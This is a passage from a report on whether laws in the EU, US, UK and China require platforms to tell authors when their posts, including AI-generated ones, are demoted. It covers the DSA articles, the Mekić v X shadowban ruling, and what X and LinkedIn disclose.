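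Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, starting on the day the platform informs them. The platform can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. A user can also go to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. Micro and small companies are exempt from these complaint rules but still have to give reasons for downranking.

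Agents that write appeals in bulk could overwhelm this system. The DSA lets platforms warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, then suspend processing of their complaints. This should work against one persistent account, but an operator with 1,000 accounts can send one complaint from each.

### What platforms must publish

Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria and why some matter more than others. It doesn't require them to list every parameter or publish numerical weights. X's August 2026 release disclosed more than Article 27 requires, but publishing code doesn't replace a statement to each affected author.

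Article 15 may be more useful for judging AI classifiers. It requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. LinkedIn is one of them, so it could use these reports to explain what its 94% figure means and whether the classifier works as well in Polish as in English.

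Practice has fallen well short of this. In January 2026 the DSA Observatory, a research project in Amsterdam, called the accuracy indicators published so far "essentially meaningless", as quoted in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026).

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives regulators and vetted researchers access to more information than downranked users get. Regulators can make a very large platform explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, under procedures that the Commission adopted in July 2025. They could in principle ask for records that outside auditors lack, such as which posts a platform flagged as synthetic, what penalty it applied and how many views the posts got.

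A platform can ask for changes to such a request if the data would expose trade secrets or create security vulnerabilities. Onyx Digital Intelligence finds no similar exception in the articles on notice and ranking, so a platform can't refuse to give reasons because they might help evaders. Those articles also don't require a platform to publish classifier prompts, model weights or source code, so X could lawfully withhold its spam instructions without an exception.

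### The Amsterdam shadowban case

Danny Mekić, a legal academic, brought what Leerssen believes was the first shadowbanning case to reach a ruling under the DSA. In October 2023 Mekić posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software associated the post with child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name when people tried to mention him and hid his posts from search results and from the feeds of people who didn't follow him. He learned of this only because other users told him they couldn't find him.

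Mekić wrote to X and got an automated acknowledgement, according to the Amsterdam District Court (2024). X also pointed to a November message describing its automated systems in general terms, but couldn't show that Mekić had received it. In January 2024, three months after the restriction, X's representative confirmed which post had caused it and that the post had broken no rule.

The court ruled on 5 July 2024 that X had breached both its contract and Article 17. X argued that the article covers restrictions on specific posts, not whole accounts, but the court said that reducing an account's visibility reduces the visibility of everything on it. X also argued that individual notices would be disproportionate given the number of posts it handles. The court found that X had not substantiated this and that the DSA imposes stricter obligations on very large platforms. The same reasoning would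 apply to a platform that demotes millions of AI posts.

X had also relied on terms that let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The court found these terms unfair under EU consumer law. Mekić got the $1.87 he had asked for, the price of about six days of his monthly subscription. The court didn't order X to send a new statement, because X had explained the restriction during the case and had already lifted it.

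Leerssen himself has raised the concern that notices could be costly and help spammers, but he thinks it is mostly theoretical while platforms comply so poorly. He sees proof as a bigger problem, because users who suspect that their posts were demoted in other people's feeds may be unable to show this in court. He expects regulators, auditors and researchers with access to data to be better placed to do so.

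Data protection law offers another route, which might cover demotions that Article 17 misses because a request for personal data doesn't depend on whether a post broke a platform's terms. In a parallel case, the court ordered X to tell Mekić how it had processed his personal data, backed by a €4,000 penalty, according to Leiden University (2025). On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered extensive access to the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. The order covers the profiling information behind the shadowban, according to the OECD's *Dutch Court Orders X (Twitter) to Disclose AI Profiling Data to User* (2026). Mekić needed two and a half years to win that order, although the restriction had lasted only days.

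Damages can be larger. Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, won €27,279.03 from Meta for wrongful and undisclosed visibility restrictions. That case predated the DSA and rested on data protection law.

### The public database and the Commission

Platforms, except micro and small ones, must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public database. Sekwenz counted roughly 19 million demotions of "synthetic media" there, but platforms report these themselves and don't submit demotions that they don't treat as restrictions.

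The records also have quality problems. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, especially in X's data. Platforms may have improved since those 2023 filings, but a count of demotions still depends heavily on how each company fills in the form.

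The database could help test whether LinkedIn treats its rule against generic posts as a restriction. If LinkedIn does, the number of demotions it reports should have risen after May 2026. If that number stayed flat while LinkedIn claimed a 40% fall in views of slop, LinkedIn was probably either treating the change as ordinary ranking or failing to file the required reports.

The Commission hasn't yet put much pressure on platforms that demote content without telling users. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X on 5 December 2025, concerned misleading blue checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. In January 2026 it extended a separate investigation of X to cover how the company manages the risks of its recommender systems, and that case was still open in August. It has also been investigating Meta since 2024, partly over whether Facebook and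 Instagram properly notify users when they demote political content. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process didn't let people explain themselves or submit evidence.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. In March 2026 an appeals court upheld an order that Meta let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands see posts chronologically, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). A lower ranking score has no effect in a chronological feed, so a demoted author's followers could see the posts again. They would also see more from followed accounts that post constantly, which would help producers of slop.

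### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

US platforms have constitutional protection for many ranking decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limit how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that the First Amendment protects, as expression, choosing and ordering other people's posts in a feed such as Facebook's. The majority did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that it might not apply if a company let an AI tool determine what counts as objectionable.

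Demoting AI slop under a written policy therefore looks well protected. The protection is less clear when a ranking model has learned to demote certain writing without anyone at the company choosing that result.

Florida's law is unusual in covering shadowbanning directly. It requires large platforms to send users a written notice with a "thorough rationale" within seven days of limiting their exposure, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Users could claim up to $100,000 in damages. A federal appeals court found in 2022 that the duty to explain each decision was probably unconstitutional, because the cost and the threat of lawsuits would discourage moderation. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the lower courts to examine whether such duties unduly burden platforms' expression. Texas's law requires notice for removals, so a platform could comply and still demote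 people without telling them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025 and asked for public comments on shadowbanning and demonetisation. The inquiry created no duty to notify anyone. But the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a platform that promises notice and doesn't give it takes more legal risk than one that promises nothing. This could discourage voluntary transparency.

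The UK's Online Safety Act requires some downranking. Under codes from the regulator Ofcom that took effect in July 2025, platforms with risky recommender systems must keep material such as posts promoting suicide or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and give some other harmful content less prominence. These rules apply to harmful content whether or not AI made it.

The Act also requires platforms to let people complain if automated detection makes their content less likely to reach others and they think the platform used the technology in breach of its terms. It doesn't require platforms to tell people about the demotion, so they may never know they have grounds to complain.

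China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to publish the basic principles and main workings of their systems, let users switch off personalised recommendations and run complaint channels. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state. Since September 2025, platforms have had to check uploads for AI metadata and label them as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. Viewers and creators can see these labels, but neither set of rules requires platforms to tell creators how much they have cut a post's reach. A comparison by Onyx Digital Intelligence also lists no right for users to find out about a demotion in any of these three countries, though it covers each in only one line.

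### What X and LinkedIn disclose voluntarily

Elon Musk promised in December 2022 that Twitter would show users whether it had shadowbanned them, why, and how to appeal. X's "Under the Hood" page, released in August 2026, does only part of this. X offered it first to a random group of regular posters whose accounts were at least a year old.

Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) describes the file one user received. According to the file, which covered July, X had labelled two of the account's 383 posts as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who didn't follow the author. The file didn't identify the two posts. The labels came from one of X's "high recall" spam checks, so one or both could easily have been mistakes.

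X generated the file on 8 August, so the author couldn't have learned about a restriction from early July until more than a month later. Some of X's labels last only 30 days and could expire before the author saw them. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, when X's code for scoring replies keeps a reason, it stores the last 500 characters of the model's reasoning. However, the file Roboin Blog received contained only a standard description of the label.

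X does not disclose which posts it labelled, perhaps to slow down spammers, but an operator with 20 eligible accounts could post a different kind of content from each and compare the percentages.

LinkedIn notifies authors in a post's analytics when other members have flagged that post as AI slop, according to TechCentral.ie. Authors do not learn from this notice whether LinkedIn then showed the post to fewer people.

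| What an author might want to know | X's monthly file | LinkedIn's flag notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which post? | No, only a count | Yes |
| Did the platform cut its reach? | Yes, for labelled posts | No |
| What triggered this? | A general category, such as possible spam | Reports by members |
| How can I contest it? | Links to general help pages | Not announced |

A notice that readers flagged a post doesn't tell its author whether LinkedIn demoted it. If three of a post's 50,000 readers flag it, LinkedIn may reasonably do nothing, but the author could still assume that the flags explain a week of low reach. LinkedIn's classifier could also demote a post that nobody had flagged, and the author's analytics would show no flags. The private notices that LinkedIn has promised about heavy AI use would come closer to disclosing its own judgement. If LinkedIn demotes a post in the EU for breaking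 its terms, neither kind of notice is enough unless it also states the restriction, the reasons and how to appeal.
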